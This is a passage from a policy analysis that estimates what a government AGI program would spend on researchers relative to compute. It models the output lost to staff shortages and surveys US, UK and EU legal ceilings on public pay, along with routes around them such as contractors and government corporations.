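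The highest share, 49% for Gemini Ultra, is probably unusual. Google designs its own chips, which cost it less than chips bought from a supplier, and it listed 941 contributors, many of whom did very little of the work. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, contributors rose from 25 to 284 and hardware costs from $4 million to $90 million, but the staff share changed little. Cottier and colleagues warned against extending the share to later models.

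| | Staff cost | Compute cost | Staff cost per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models, 2020–2023 | 29–49% of development cost | 51–71% of development cost | $0.41–0.96 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $7.0–7.8 billion (estimated) | $17.2 billion (Microsoft only) | $0.41–0.45 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $3.15 billion | $8.95 billion | $0.35 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $1.7 billion | $9.8 billion | $0.17 |

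The rows are not quite comparable, because the company figures include salespeople and the compute that serves customers, while the model figures include neither. It is still fairly clear that staff have become cheaper relative to compute, even though Anthropic's average cost per employee is almost four times the $330,000 that Cottier and colleagues used. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $7.4 million a year on compute per employee.

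In most fields, research money goes mainly to people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites National Science Foundation data in which labor accounts for around 70% of research and development spending, and uses the figure in a model of technological progress. A government used to funding ordinary science would find the proportions reversed in an AGI program, where compute would cost more than staff.

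The staff share also depends on whether the accounts count the full purchase price of the chips or only the value used up. The chips that trained GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, but the model's whole development used up only $90 million of their value. If GPT-4's staff had cost $50 million, an invented figure, they would have made up 36% of combined staff and hardware costs based on the value used up, but only 6% based on the purchase price. A government that buys its chips outright will therefore report a low staff share in its first years, even though it will still own the chips afterward.

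### Three sizes and three pay levels

The wage bill of a public program can be anything from about $0.1 billion to $24 billion a year, depending on its size, its pay and the number of stars it hires. The table uses the three program sizes from the earlier headcount estimates, with 4,000 people for the middle one. Its three pay levels are:

- **A public scale of $250,000.** This assumes a salary of $200,000 and another quarter for benefits and payroll tax.
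- **CFG's €500,000.** This is $560,000 at $1.12 to the euro. Kitson (2026), in *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*, converted $16.3 billion to €14.5 billion in early November, which implies this rate.
- **Anthropic's average of $1.28 million.** This is the third-quarter cost at an annual rate.

The second figure in each cell is the bill if 100 of the employees instead cost $50 million each.

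| Program | Public scale | €500,000 | Anthropic's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core team of 500 | $0.13 billion / $5.1 billion | $0.28 billion / $5.2 billion | $0.64 billion / $5.5 billion |
| Lab of 4,000 | $1.0 billion / $6.0 billion | $2.2 billion / $7.2 billion | $5.1 billion / $10.0 billion |
| Merger of 15,000 | $3.8 billion / $8.7 billion | $8.4 billion / $13.3 billion | $19.2 billion / $24.1 billion |

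For a lab of 4,000, raising everyone from the public scale to Anthropic's average adds $4.1 billion a year. Hiring 100 stars adds $4.9 billion. If the other 3,900 staff were paid on the public scale, those 100 people would be 2.5% of the staff and receive 84% of the pay, which would be hard to defend to their colleagues or to a legislature.

A more realistic wage bill for this lab is the $7.7 billion estimated earlier, which includes 20 very large pay packages and the replacement of old stock awards.

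### An American and a European budget

Berg and Ho set aside a fifth of the money in their calculation for costs other than hardware, or about $24 billion a year in the Manhattan-sized case. Elsewhere they treat hardware as about 80% of the total cost of owning compute, so this fifth seems to cover power, buildings and the like, not researchers' pay. If so, the wage bill would come on top of the $122 billion.

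If Congress refused to add the money, the program would have to buy 5.6% less compute to pay 5,300 people at Anthropic's average. Berg and Ho assume that a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year. At that rate, the improvement would offset the 5.6% cut in less than three months.

CFG's plan has far less room for frontier-lab pay. CFG budgeted €27.0 billion over three years for everything except staff. At Anthropic's average the calculation becomes:

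3,000 × $1.28 million = $3.84 billion a year

$3.84 billion ÷ 1.12 = €3.43 billion a year, or €10.3 billion over three years

€10.3 billion ÷ (€10.3 billion + €27.0 billion) = 28%

At frontier-lab pay, the staff share of the budget doubles from 14% to 28%, and the total rises from the planned €31.5 billion to €37.3 billion. If the total could not rise, a third of it would go to staff, and the lab would have to cut €5.8 billion elsewhere, the price of about 89,000 of the 200,000 superchips in the plan. The exchange rate makes little difference to the staff share of the larger budget, which would be 29% at $1.05 to the euro and 26% at $1.20.

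The next table adds several wage bills to the other spending in each of the three budgets and shows staff cost as a share of the new total. For the European plan, the other spending is €9 billion ($10.1 billion) a year.

| Program and pay | Manhattan scale | Apollo scale | European plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core team of 500, Anthropic's average | 0.5% | 0.3% | 6% |
| Lab of 4,000, public scale | 0.8% | 0.4% | 9% |
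| Lab of 4,000, €500,000 | 1.8% | 0.9% | 18% |
| Lab of 4,000, Anthropic's average | 4.0% | 2.1% | 34% |
| The same lab with 100 stars | 7.6% | 3.9% | 50% |
| Merger of 15,000, Anthropic's average | 13.6% | 7.3% | — |

(The last row has no European figure because merging three frontier labs would bring in far more compute than the European plan could buy.)

The claim that staff costs are negligible therefore holds for a US program on the scale of the Manhattan Project, unless the government takes over several labs with all their employees. It does not hold in Europe if pay is close to frontier-lab levels. It also fits the labs poorly. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $39 billion a year on compute, a third of Berg and Ho's smaller budget, and staff still account for a tenth of its spending.

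Income tax makes the staff somewhat cheaper for the state than the tables suggest. If a third of their pay came back as federal income tax, the $6.8 billion wage bill would cost the US government about $4.5 billion. Not all of the difference is a real saving, because researchers who come from a lab were already paying tax there. Lost tax also reduces the savings from low public pay. When a researcher moves from $1.28 million at a lab to $250,000 in the program, the program pays about $1 million less than it would at the lab's rate, but the Treasury could lose roughly $340,000 in tax unless the lab hires a replacement at similar pay. In a jointly funded European lab, the tax would go to the countries where the staff live, and many international organizations exempt their employees from national income tax.

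### Why a small share can have a large effect

A production function, which gives the output from any mix of inputs, can show how much a shortage of researchers would cost the program. With research labor *L*, compute *K* and a constant elasticity of substitution, it is:

output = [*s* × *L*^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − *s*) × *K*^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here σ is the elasticity, and *L* and *K* both equal 1 in a fully staffed program. The weight *s* equals the staff's share of total cost if the program has chosen the cheapest mix of staff and compute for its output. Staff and compute are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes *L*^*s* × *K*^(1 − *s*).

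*L* measures effective labor, which depends on skill as well as headcount. A program can fill every post and still lose most of its effective labor if the people it hires are much less productive than the ones it wanted.

Suppose staff are 5% of cost, roughly the share for 5,300 people in the Manhattan-sized project, and the program loses 90% of its effective research labor. At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent inside the brackets is −1, so the labor term is 0.05 ÷ 0.1, or 0.5. Adding the compute term of 0.95 gives 1.45. Output falls to 1 ÷ 1.45, or 69% of its earlier level, a 31% loss even though staff were only 5% of cost.

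The table gives the loss at four elasticities and the extra compute needed to offset it on a $122 billion compute budget.

| Elasticity | Output lost with half the labor | Compute to make up for it | Output lost with a tenth of the labor | Compute to make up for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | $3.8 billion | 7% | $9 billion |
| 1 | 3% | $4.5 billion | 11% | $16 billion |
| 0.5 | 5% | $6.8 billion | 31% | $110 billion |
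| 0.2 | 13% | $58 billion | 79% | No amount is enough |

Paying 5,300 people Anthropic's average would cost about $5.5 billion a year more than paying them on the public scale. At an elasticity of 1, if staff on the public scale were half as productive, the state could make up the loss with $4.5 billion of extra compute, which would be cheaper than raising pay. At an elasticity of 0.5, raising pay would be slightly cheaper. If the program lost nine tenths of its effective labor, higher pay would be worth the money at every elasticity in the table.

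Losing staff reduces output more when the compute budget is smaller, because staff then make up a larger share of cost. In the European plan at Anthropic's average pay, staff are 28% of cost, and losing nine tenths of the labor would cut output by 35% at an elasticity of 2 and by 48% at an elasticity of 1.

The cost share can also be misleading as a weight. A government that sets its compute budget by comparison with Apollo hasn't chosen the cheapest mix. Suppose a program starts with Anthropic's shares, 10% for staff and 90% for everything else, then triples everything except the staff. Staff fall to 3.6% of cost. If the elasticity is 0.5, however, hiring 1% more labor would now raise output by 0.25%, compared with 0.1% before. The additional compute has made each researcher more valuable, even though the budget makes them look less important. (This treats all of Anthropic's spending as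 research, so the exact numbers are only illustrative.)

### Estimates from lab data

Economists have made one direct attempt to estimate this elasticity for frontier labs, and it produced two very different results. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024. They asked whether a shortage of compute would stop AI from rapidly improving itself, but the same elasticity determines what happens when a program is short of researchers.

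The estimate of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute comes from how the labs responded to prices. When researchers become more expensive relative to compute, a lab that can easily replace them with compute will use much more compute per researcher. The main specification, which measures research compute in ordinary units of computation, gave an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, if researchers became twice as expensive relative to compute, a lab would use about six times as much compute per researcher.

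The second specification, which measures compute by how many experiments it allows at close to the size of the lab's newest models, gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that a lab needs people and large experiments in fixed proportions.

Both specifications have to explain why labs spent a growing share of their research money on compute. A unit of computation became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and if that is the relevant price, labs were probably using compute to replace researchers. But models also grew, and the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, labs spent a larger share on compute even as it became more expensive, probably because they couldn't do without it.

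If staff make up 5% of a program's cost, losing 90% of its labor would reduce output by 6% under the first estimate and by almost 90% under the second. The choice between the estimates therefore matters more than any of the pay figures.

The data for the first estimate are better, but its value depends on the method. When Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onward, the estimate fell to 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1. A different calculation of compute prices gave 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar to the others, but it is below 1, which makes staff and compute weak complements instead of substitutes. They also point out that adding the size of the labs' training runs to the regression changed the estimate, which shouldn't happen if the first specification were right.

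The second estimate has a more serious data problem. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every lab, in every year, used a third as much compute for research as for training. The ratio comes from one press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. It fixes the number of near-frontier experiments each lab could run, which is one of the two inputs the specification is supposed to measure. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

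Both estimates use only 27 observations, one per lab per year. The headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites rather than financial accounts. For these reasons, a government shouldn't base a budget on either estimate.

The second specification nevertheless seems closer to what a Manhattan-sized project would do. Berg and Ho envision a single enormous training run, and they expect the preparatory experiments and trial runs to take time. If small experiments predicted the results of large ones well, the program could rely more on inexpensive compute and less on researchers' judgment. A program whose important experiments all have to be large would need experienced people to decide which ones to run.

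A later paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), sets the elasticity at 0.61, between the two estimates, with a range from 0 to 0.83. It takes the central value from GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI automation, rather than measuring it again. Similar growth models use 0.5 to 0.67, based on how capital replaces labor in the wider economy. At 0.61, a program that spends 5% of its budget on staff would lose 22% of its output if it lost nine tenths of its labor.

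Tadepalli also models a different use of compute, which is running AI systems that do researchers' work, whereas the compute in Whitfill and Wu's study runs experiments. In Tadepalli's model, AI can do some research tasks and people have to do the rest. Doing more of one kind of task can't easily make up for doing less of another, so people remain important as long as some tasks are left to them.

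Suppose a program's AI systems supply 9 units of research labor and its human staff supply 1, and the AI can perform 90% of the tasks. If nine tenths of the staff leave, 9.1 of the 10 units remain, a loss of 9%. In Tadepalli's model, the program loses 36% of its research, because the few people who remain have to cover all the tasks that AI can't perform.

The loss would shrink quickly if AI kept automating tasks at its recent rate. Tadepalli estimates that rate from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. The time horizon doubled every 131 days from 2023 onward, and by his central estimate each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still requires people. One doubling would reduce the share of work that requires people from 10% to 4%, and losing nine tenths of the people would then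 reduce output by 14% instead of 36%.

That central estimate is uncertain, since his range runs from 30% to 73% per doubling. It also assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. Choosing a good research question may take an experienced person only an afternoon, but agents did it badly in 2026.

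## Legal limits on public pay

A US government agency can normally pay an AI researcher a salary of at most $197,200 a year. The average Anthropic employee earns about six times as much, or $1.2 million, with roughly $375,000 in cash and $830,000 in stock. Like the official ceilings, this total excludes benefits and payroll tax. Exceptions in US law allow up to about $400,000 in practice, but they cover few people. The British and EU teams that hire AI researchers offer close to the ordinary US ceiling.

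### The standard US ceilings

Most professional staff in the US government are on the General Schedule, a pay scale with 15 grades of ten steps each, and also receive a supplement that depends on local wages. By law, salary and supplement together can't exceed level IV of the Executive Schedule, the five-level scale for cabinet secretaries and other senior appointees. In the White House (2025) pay tables for 2026, level IV is $197,200 and level I, the highest, is $253,100. OPM's *January 2026 Pay Adjustments* puts the general raise that January at 1%, which lifted the General Schedule ceiling by $2,000.

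Senior staff reach this ceiling quickly in expensive cities. In the Dallas area, grade 15 starts at $160,836 and reaches the ceiling at the eighth step, according to the NRC's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW*. In San Francisco, where several labs are based, the local supplement is 46.34% and grade 15 reaches the ceiling at the third step, so a senior researcher there would get almost no raises.

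Members of the Senior Executive Service, who run most federal programs, can earn up to $228,000 if their agency has a certified system for appraising performance, and $209,600 if it doesn't. The same limits apply to a small group of senior scientific posts without management duties.

Limits on total annual pay reduce how much bonuses can help. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood, America First Policy Institute) explains that an agency can give an employee an award of up to $10,000 a year, or $25,000 with approval from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). With approval, it can also raise the usual limit on bonuses from 25% to 50% of salary. But a General Schedule employee's total pay for the year can't exceed level I of the Executive Schedule, which is $253,100. If a researcher with a salary of $197,200 received a 50% bonus, the total would be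 $295,800, and the agency would have to hold back $42,700 until the next year, when it would count toward that year's limit. Some senior executives and scientists have a higher limit on total pay, equal to the vice president's salary of about $292,000.

### Critical position pay

The main way around these ceilings is critical position pay, which Congress created in 1990 for posts that require an extremely high level of expertise and are critical to an important mission. An agency may use it only as far as necessary to recruit or keep an exceptionally well-qualified person. Under the statute (OpenJurist, *5 USC 5377*), OPM can authorize no more than 800 of these positions at a time across the government.

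Agencies have never come near that number. They used the authority 7 times in fiscal year 2014, 7 times in 2015 and 34 times in 2016, according to Government Accountability Office figures reported by Federal Times. OPM's *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026) reports that OPM had open authorizations for 65 positions in 15 agencies in 2025, but that only 25 people received the higher pay, which is 3% of the number the statute allows.

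OPM blamed its own regulations for part of this and changed them on August 26, 2026. Previously, the usual maximum was level II, or $228,000. An agency had to show "exceptional circumstances" to pay up to level I. To pay more than that, it needed the president's written approval, which was limited to "rare circumstances". The regulations didn't define either phrase. Now the usual maximum is level I, and the director of OPM can approve a higher rate after consulting the White House budget office.

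The new rule sets no upper limit on the rate the director may approve, so on paper the government could pay a researcher $1.2 million, or even match one of Meta's offers in cash. But the highest rate on record is much lower, at $400,000, which is also the president's salary. President Trump approved pay up to that rate for up to 400 positions on May 29, 2026. Kupor (2026) wrote in *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* that no earlier administration had sought and obtained approval to go above level I.

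Those 400 positions are for investment, engineering, financial and legal professionals who will work on programs to expand the supply of critical minerals and other strategic goods, so they can't be used for AI researchers. They also count toward the 800. If the government filled them all and kept the 65 older authorizations, 335 positions would be left for everyone else. Even if an AGI program got all 335, it could fill only two thirds of a core team of 500, or 8% of a lab of 4,000.

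Critical pay is also much less secure than a stock award. *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority* (Kupor, 2026) advises agencies to tell recipients that OPM approves the rate for a limited time and that the agency may reduce it after an annual review. An employee who has received this notice can't appeal a cut. Critical pay counts as basic pay under the limit on total yearly pay, so the agency may have to defer any bonus. Clara would give up $4 million in stock vesting over four years, with no guarantee that her government salary would last as long.

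Going further would cost little. OPM estimates that paying all 400 people $400,000 instead of the level I rate would add $58.8 million a year, a little more than the cost of one researcher on a $50 million annual package.

### DARPA and other expert posts

Congress has also given some agencies their own exceptions. DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds advanced research, can fill about 140 science and engineering posts outside the normal civil service rules. Its director may pay five of these people up to 150% of level I, which is $379,650 at 2026 rates. The others have the same basic pay limit as senior scientists elsewhere in government, although DARPA can give them extra payments. Appointments last up to four years, with a possible extension of two years. This arrangement suits DARPA, whose program managers choose and oversee outside research teams for a few years before moving on, but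 a frontier lab would need many more than five highly paid posts.

ARPA-H, a similar agency for medical research, can set base pay as high as the president's salary. The Pentagon's larger scheme for "Highly Qualified Experts" allows up to 2,500 people at a time to serve for five years, plus a sixth if needed. The Pentagon can pay them more than the usual range for comparable jobs, but the extra payments can't take their total pay for the year above the vice president's salary.

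Salvador and colleagues want Congress to create a version of this scheme for AI that would let an agency's head or chief AI officer hire up to 20 experts. If ten agencies used it in full, the government would gain 200 people. That could greatly improve how agencies buy and test AI, which is the proposal's aim. An AGI program would need more places, and if the scheme copied the Pentagon's pay limit, it would pay less than a quarter of what the average Anthropic employee earns.

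### What recent federal AI jobs pay

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does the federal work closest to that of a frontier lab. It tests advanced models for security risks and advertises for people with experience that labs also want, such as building state-of-the-art systems to train or evaluate AI. In December 2025 it offered an AI research scientist $120,579 to $195,200 a year, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. Two months later it offered $121,785 to $197,200 for a security research post, according to FreshGovJobs' *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* (2026).

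CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has its own pay system and can reward good performance, but the top of both salary ranges was that year's General Schedule ceiling. According to the USAJOBS posting, NIST hired for the security post under direct-hire authority, which lets an agency with a severe shortage of candidates skip the usual ranking. This speeds up hiring but does not raise pay. The appointment was temporary, and NIST could extend it up to four years. The research scientist had to be a US citizen, so many people at the labs were ineligible regardless of salary.

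The US Tech Force pays $150,000 to $200,000 a year and hires people for one or two years. Most of its positions are in grades 13 and 14 of the General Schedule, according to Fortune (2025). The government planned to hire about 1,000 people a year, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month. By early June 2026 it had hired about 200. *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) reports that about 500 engineers had started work by mid-November. The program's early-career recruits often have other job offers in the same range. The program shows that the government can recruit software engineers at these salaries, but an AGI program would also need senior researchers.

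The newest scheme is the "AI National Security Strategic Reserve", a group of experts from outside the government who would help it when needed. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave OPM 120 days to begin setting it up. The memorandum also directs agencies to use their special hiring and pay authorities for AI specialists, but it sets no pay rate for the reserve and creates no new authority. Small Wars Journal (2026) called the idea novel and untested, and listed competing private-sector pay among its substantial problems.

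Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI* interprets the reserve as an implicit admission that the government can't permanently hire the AI talent it would need in a crisis. That seems right, and part-time work makes the pay gap less important. Salvador and colleagues had already proposed a reserve whose members would work up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. That is half a working year, and at the General Schedule ceiling it would pay $98,600 on top of a lab salary. A reserve like this could provide advice or help in an emergency, but a lab can't train frontier models with researchers who spend the other half of the year at its competitors.

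The "AI Force" has no pay terms. Trump announced it on September 19, 2026 (CBS News, *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*). He compared it to the Space Force but gave few details about its mission, authority or place in the government (Graham, 2026, *Trump wants an 'AI Force.' What would that actually look like?*). If it became a military service like the Space Force, its uniformed members would be on the military pay scale, which caps basic pay at level II for generals and level V ($184,900) for colonels and below. Most researchers would then have a lower salary ceiling than a civilian in grade 15.

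Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the White House's AI task force (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). The task force is due to report in early 2027, and a decision on an AI Force and its pay is unlikely before then.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government team that tests frontier models, advertised research jobs in 2025 at £65,000 to £145,000 (about $193,000 at $1.33 to the pound) a year. At the top level, more than half of the package was a technical allowance on top of the ordinary civil service salary. Staff also receive a civil service pension, which is more generous than most private pensions but worth far less than the stock that frontier labs offer.

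A British department generally needs approval from the chief secretary to the Treasury, a minister, before offering a new senior appointee more than a set amount. The government introduced this rule in 2010 with a threshold of £142,500, the prime minister's salary at the time, and raised the threshold to £150,000 in 2018. The institute's top package was just below that figure, which suggests the threshold influenced it. The rule is more flexible than a US statutory ceiling because one minister can approve an exception, but a program with hundreds of highly paid researchers would need a general exemption.

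The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Parliament created in 2022 to fund ambitious research, is one possible model for such an exemption. Its staff aren't civil servants, and it has much more freedom to set their pay. But ARIA is small and mostly pays outside teams to do research, so it has not tested this freedom on a workforce of thousands.

The EU's AI Office enforces the rules for the most capable AI models. It is part of the European Commission, so its permanent professional staff are on the same pay scale, grades AD5 to AD16, as the Commission's lawyers and economists. Many of its technical specialists are contract agents, who have fixed-term jobs and are paid on a separate, lower scale.

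In late 2024 the Commission advertised for a lead scientific adviser for the office, at grade AD13 and a basic salary of roughly €13,500 to €15,000 a month. The top of that range is €180,000 a year, or about $202,000 at the earlier exchange rate of $1.12 per euro. Someone who moved to Brussels from abroad for the job would normally get an expatriation allowance of another 16%. EU staff pay an EU tax on their salary instead of national income tax, so the pay gap can be smaller after tax than before.

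The Commission had received hundreds of applications for the adviser's post, but the post was still vacant in June 2025, weeks before the rules for general-purpose AI models took effect. Low pay may have kept the strongest candidates away, but a slow selection process could also explain the delay.

| Employer or rule | Highest yearly pay | Number of people | Anthropic's average pay as a multiple |
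|---|---|---|---|
| US General Schedule, including CAISI | $197,200 | No fixed limit | 6.1 |
| US senior executives and scientists | $228,000 | Limited number of posts | 5.3 |
| Critical position pay, normal maximum | $253,100 | 800 at a time | 4.8 |
| DARPA's best-paid posts | $379,650 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Critical position pay, highest approved | $400,000 | 400, for investment programs | 3.0 |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | £145,000 | Depends on budget | 6.2 |
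| EU lead scientific adviser | €180,000 | 1 | 6.0 |

The multiples use Anthropic's average for all employees, so they understate the gap for researchers. At the three-to-one pay ratio assumed earlier, technical staff earn about one and a half times the average, and the General Schedule ceiling would be about a ninth of their pay.

### Why the ceilings exist

Federal civil service law aims for equal pay for substantially equal work. If CAISI paid a researcher $1.2 million, a physicist with similar experience at the same institute could reasonably object to earning a sixth as much. Without pay ceilings, agencies could also use taxpayers' money to bid against each other for the same people. OPM's 2026 guidance already allows agencies to use critical position pay to recruit from one another.

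Pay ceilings also replace a check on spending that public agencies lack. If Meta overpays a researcher, its shareholders bear the loss and can sell their shares. Taxpayers can't withdraw their money from an agency that overpays, so legislators limit its discretion in advance. They also require OPM to report each year how many positions receive critical pay. Only one public commenter responded substantively to the 2026 rule, supporting the change but urging OPM to reserve the higher pay for truly critical roles.

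This argument is weaker for an AGI program the size of the Manhattan Project than for an ordinary agency, because a strict limit on salaries would protect only a small part of the program's budget. But voters can more easily understand and resent a $1 million salary than a badly planned $100 million training run.

Politicians' own pay is another reason. Members of Congress used to earn the same as officials on level II, but they have refused raises since 2009 and still earn $174,000, which is $54,000 less than the level II rate for 2026. To pay government researchers $1.2 million, they would have to approve salaries almost seven times their own. The General Schedule ceiling is tied to level IV, so raising level IV to lift the ceiling would also raise the official rate for hundreds of political appointees, many of whom are under a pay freeze.

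### What it takes to lift a ceiling

OPM can change its own regulations in a few months. It proposed the new rule on critical position pay on April 24, 2026, accepted comments for 30 days and put the final version into effect on August 26. Such a change can remove paperwork and lower the level of approval a salary needs, but it can't raise the limit of 800 positions, which is in the statute.

An exception for one person is quicker but requires a detailed case. To pay a researcher more than $253,100, an agency must give OPM salary data for comparable jobs, evidence that it has struggled to recruit at normal rates, proof that the candidate is exceptionally well qualified, and an explanation of why other pay options would not work. An agency could manage this for 20 research leaders, and the frontier labs' published accounts would provide much of the salary data. The director of OPM would still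 have to approve packages worth more than a hundred times the president's salary.

Congress would have to pass a new statute to pay a whole lab at frontier rates. It could raise the limit of 800 positions or exempt the program from the pay scales, as it has done on a small scale for DARPA. In the EU, member governments and the European Parliament would have to amend the regulations that govern all EU staff or set up a separate body with its own pay rules. The British government would have the easiest task, because ministers can approve exceptions and ARIA provides a legal model.

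Under current law, a US agency with 4,000 staff could pay 335 people $400,000 each if it received every remaining critical position. It could pay the other 3,665 at most $197,200 each, which would bring total salaries to about $860 million a year. Paying everyone what the average Anthropic employee earns would cost $4.8 billion a year. Even if Congress provided that amount, the agency could legally spend less than a fifth of it on salaries.

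## Ways a state can pay above its own scales

A government can pay AI researchers more than its own scales allow by having someone else employ them or by setting up a public body with separate pay rules. In 2026 a US contractor can recover up to $695,000 of an employee's yearly pay from the government, about three and a half times the General Schedule ceiling. The chief executive of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned electricity company, made $10.5 million in 2023. Politicians can still force such pay down, and by November 2026 TVA's chief could earn at most just under $1 million.

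| Route | Employer | Main limit on pay | Highest yearly pay on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor-operated laboratory | University or company | Government reimburses up to $695,000 per person, with exceptions | More than $1 million (director of Los Alamos) |
| Government corporation | The corporation | Market survey and the board's judgment | $10.5 million (TVA's chief executive) |
| European Joint Undertaking | The Joint Undertaking | Its founding regulation | EU officials' scale (EuroHPC) |
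| Fixed-price contract | The frontier lab | None | Private |
| Takeover | The lab, with the state as owner | Whatever the owner or the legislature decides | Up to $10.5 million (chief executive of AIG) |
| Secondment (a loan of staff) | The original employer | What the agency may reimburse | About $301,000 (National Science Foundation) |

### Contractor-operated laboratories

The Energy Department owns the Los Alamos and Livermore sites, but the staff work for companies that universities and engineering firms formed to run them. The department covers the companies' costs, including salaries. Under its rule on *Compensation for personal services*, it approves each company's pay policies, job classifications, salary schedules and total amount for raises, but doesn't normally review what each employee earns. However, a company needs approval for an individual's pay if that pay exceeds a threshold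 the department sets and the department's contracts cover at least half of it.

The same rule applies a government-wide cap on the pay that contractors can recover. Congress set the cap at $487,000 in 2013, about half the previous limit, and tied later increases to an index of labor costs. The cap had reached $671,000 by 2025, according to the White House's *Contractor Compensation Cap for Contracts Awarded on or after June 24, 2014* (2024). Redstone GCI, a consultancy for government contractors, calculates a cap of $695,000 for 2026.

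The cap counts salary, bonuses, deferred pay and some pension contributions, so the closest comparison is the $1.2 million that the average Anthropic employee earns before benefits and payroll tax. A company may pay its staff more than the cap but can't recover the excess, according to Redstone GCI. A contractor that matched Anthropic would have to cover the remaining $505,000 per person itself, or about $2 billion a year for a lab of 4,000.

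The contractor's most obvious source of money for these salaries is its fee, which it earns on top of its costs. A 1% fee on a $10 billion contract would yield only $100 million. But if the contract also covered a Manhattan Project-sized compute budget of $122 billion, a 1.7% fee would be enough. The government would then be paying the salaries through the fee, and Congress might well object.

An exception to the cap looks more promising. The final rule, published by the Government Publishing Office (GPO), lets an agency head create "narrowly targeted exceptions for scientists, engineers, or other specialists" after determining that the agency needs the exceptions to keep its access to skills. The wording sets no dollar limit or maximum number of people. Nextgov's *Lower contractor compensation caps now law* (2014) predicted that the exceptions could cover software developers, cybersecurity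 workers and medical researchers.

An agency head could therefore reimburse a core team of 500 at full market pay without a new pay law, if Congress had provided the money. Critical position pay, by comparison, has at most 335 places left. An exception for all 4,000 people in a lab would be much harder to describe as narrow.

Researchers who split their time between the program and commercial products would complicate the accounting. Contractors usually treat pay as an indirect cost, because many employees don't work on just one contract. Alan Chvotkin of the Professional Services Council, an industry group, told Nextgov that tracking pay contract by contract would cost much more. If Clara's lab ran the program and she spent 60% of her time on it, the lab could recover at most $417,000 of her yearly pay.

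The national laboratories pay most of their scientists far less than the cap. Livermore has in recent years advertised senior machine-learning jobs at roughly $180,000 to $230,000, at most about a third of the 2026 cap. The director of Los Alamos made more than $1 million a year in the early 2010s, but that included growth in the value of a pension. Because ordinary lab salaries are so far below the cap, the cap can't be what keeps them down. The salary schedules the Energy Department approves are a more likely reason, and an AGI program would need a new one based on frontier-lab pay.

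The government could set goals, grade the contractor's performance and replace the contractor when the contract ended, but it couldn't hire or dismiss individual researchers. It would still own the buildings and the computers, so it would probably lose less control than under the other American routes.

### A government corporation

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) employs its own staff and has its own pay plan. By law, the plan draws on an annual survey of similar jobs in private industry, publicly owned utilities and government. For 2025, TVA compared its executives' pay with pay at 28 investor-owned utilities and 11 public or nonprofit bodies. It generally uses the median as a reference and adjusts for experience and performance.

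Because TVA can't issue stock, it also grants some executives cash retention awards that vest in equal parts over three years, much like restricted shares. Donald Moul, who became chief executive in 2025, received one worth $1.05 million that year. TVA may also compensate recruits for pay they forfeit by leaving their previous employer, which is the kind of buyout Clara would need. A federal body has therefore used both devices, but for utility executives, whose forfeited stock is unlikely to have grown 24-fold.

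Moul's predecessor, Jeffrey Lyash, made $10.54 million in 2023 and about the same in 2024. Roughly $2.5 million of the 2023 total was growth in pension value. Moul made $5.7 million in 2025, and his target pay was below the 25th percentile of the market. The most TVA paid its chief in a year was about a sixth of Matt Deitke's yearly average at Meta.

In 2020, President Trump called for a $500,000 limit on the pay of the Tennessee Valley Authority's (TVA) chief. TVA replied that its pay was low for the industry and that its customers funded it, according to Fortune (2025). The White House's *Promoting Fiscal Responsibility in Compensation Practices at the Tennessee Valley Authority* (2026), a March memorandum, recommended the same limit, bonuses included, for all TVA employees. The board was to adopt the limit only if it was consistent with the pay survey, but Trump also directed the board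 to give more weight to what government officials earn.

That instruction shows a weakness in setting pay by survey, which is that whoever chooses the comparison can change the result. Suppose an AGI program found median pay of $1.2 million at the labs and $200,000 among officials. Counting the two equally would set the "market" rate at $700,000 without repealing the law that promised market pay.

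Moul announced his resignation within weeks. *Why this TVA chief exec could be more challenging to replace* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the limit would have cut his pay by more than 90% and reduced the income of over 200 employees. Energy Central reported that by the end of May TVA had cut 15 executive positions and frozen executive pay for the fiscal year, but still planned to rely on market medians instead of a fixed limit.

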